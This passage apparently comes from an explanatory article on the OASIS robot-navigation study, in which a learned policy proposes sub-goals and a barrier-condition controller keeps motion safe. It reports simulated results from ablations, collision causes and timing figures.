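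The policy cannot cancel an avoidance movement because it has no access to the motors. Pathplan had much the same role on Allen, but it received no report of what Avoid had done with its heading. In OASIS, the policy receives a report after each sub-goal on whether the controller found an acceptable solution every time, and its training penalises failures. The policy can therefore learn to propose points that the controller can reach safely.

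Hajizadeh and colleagues tested each version in 500 simulated runs across five settings, with no physical robot:

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided or left the area | Controller found no acceptable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.4% | 19.2% | 3.94% of attempts |
| Without the report to the policy | 70.6% | 25.0% | 4.51% |
| Without barrier conditions | 68.8% | 30.8% | 2.75% |
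| Without learned sub-goals | 68.4% | 31.2% | 7.58% |

The report consistently improved the success rate. Over three training runs, the full system succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time on average, against 69.9 per cent without the report. Without either the report or the penalty for failures, the rate was 71.6 per cent, so the penalty alone did not help. The comparison with the last two rows slightly favours the full system, because Hajizadeh and colleagues used the best of its three trained policies.

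Nearly one run in five still ended in a collision or outside the permitted area. The controller predicts that obstacles will keep a constant speed and direction, but the simulated ones could change both. It can also relax most of the barrier conditions, with a penalty, because enforcing them all could leave it with no possible movement. If it still finds no solution, it tries a simpler calculation and then brakes. In the most crowded setting, with seven moving obstacles and four fixed ones, the robot reached its goal in only 56 per cent of runs.

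On a workstation, the controller took an average of 36 milliseconds to calculate each command. That fits within its 100-millisecond cycle, but ReflexArc has to move the robot's arm within 10 milliseconds.
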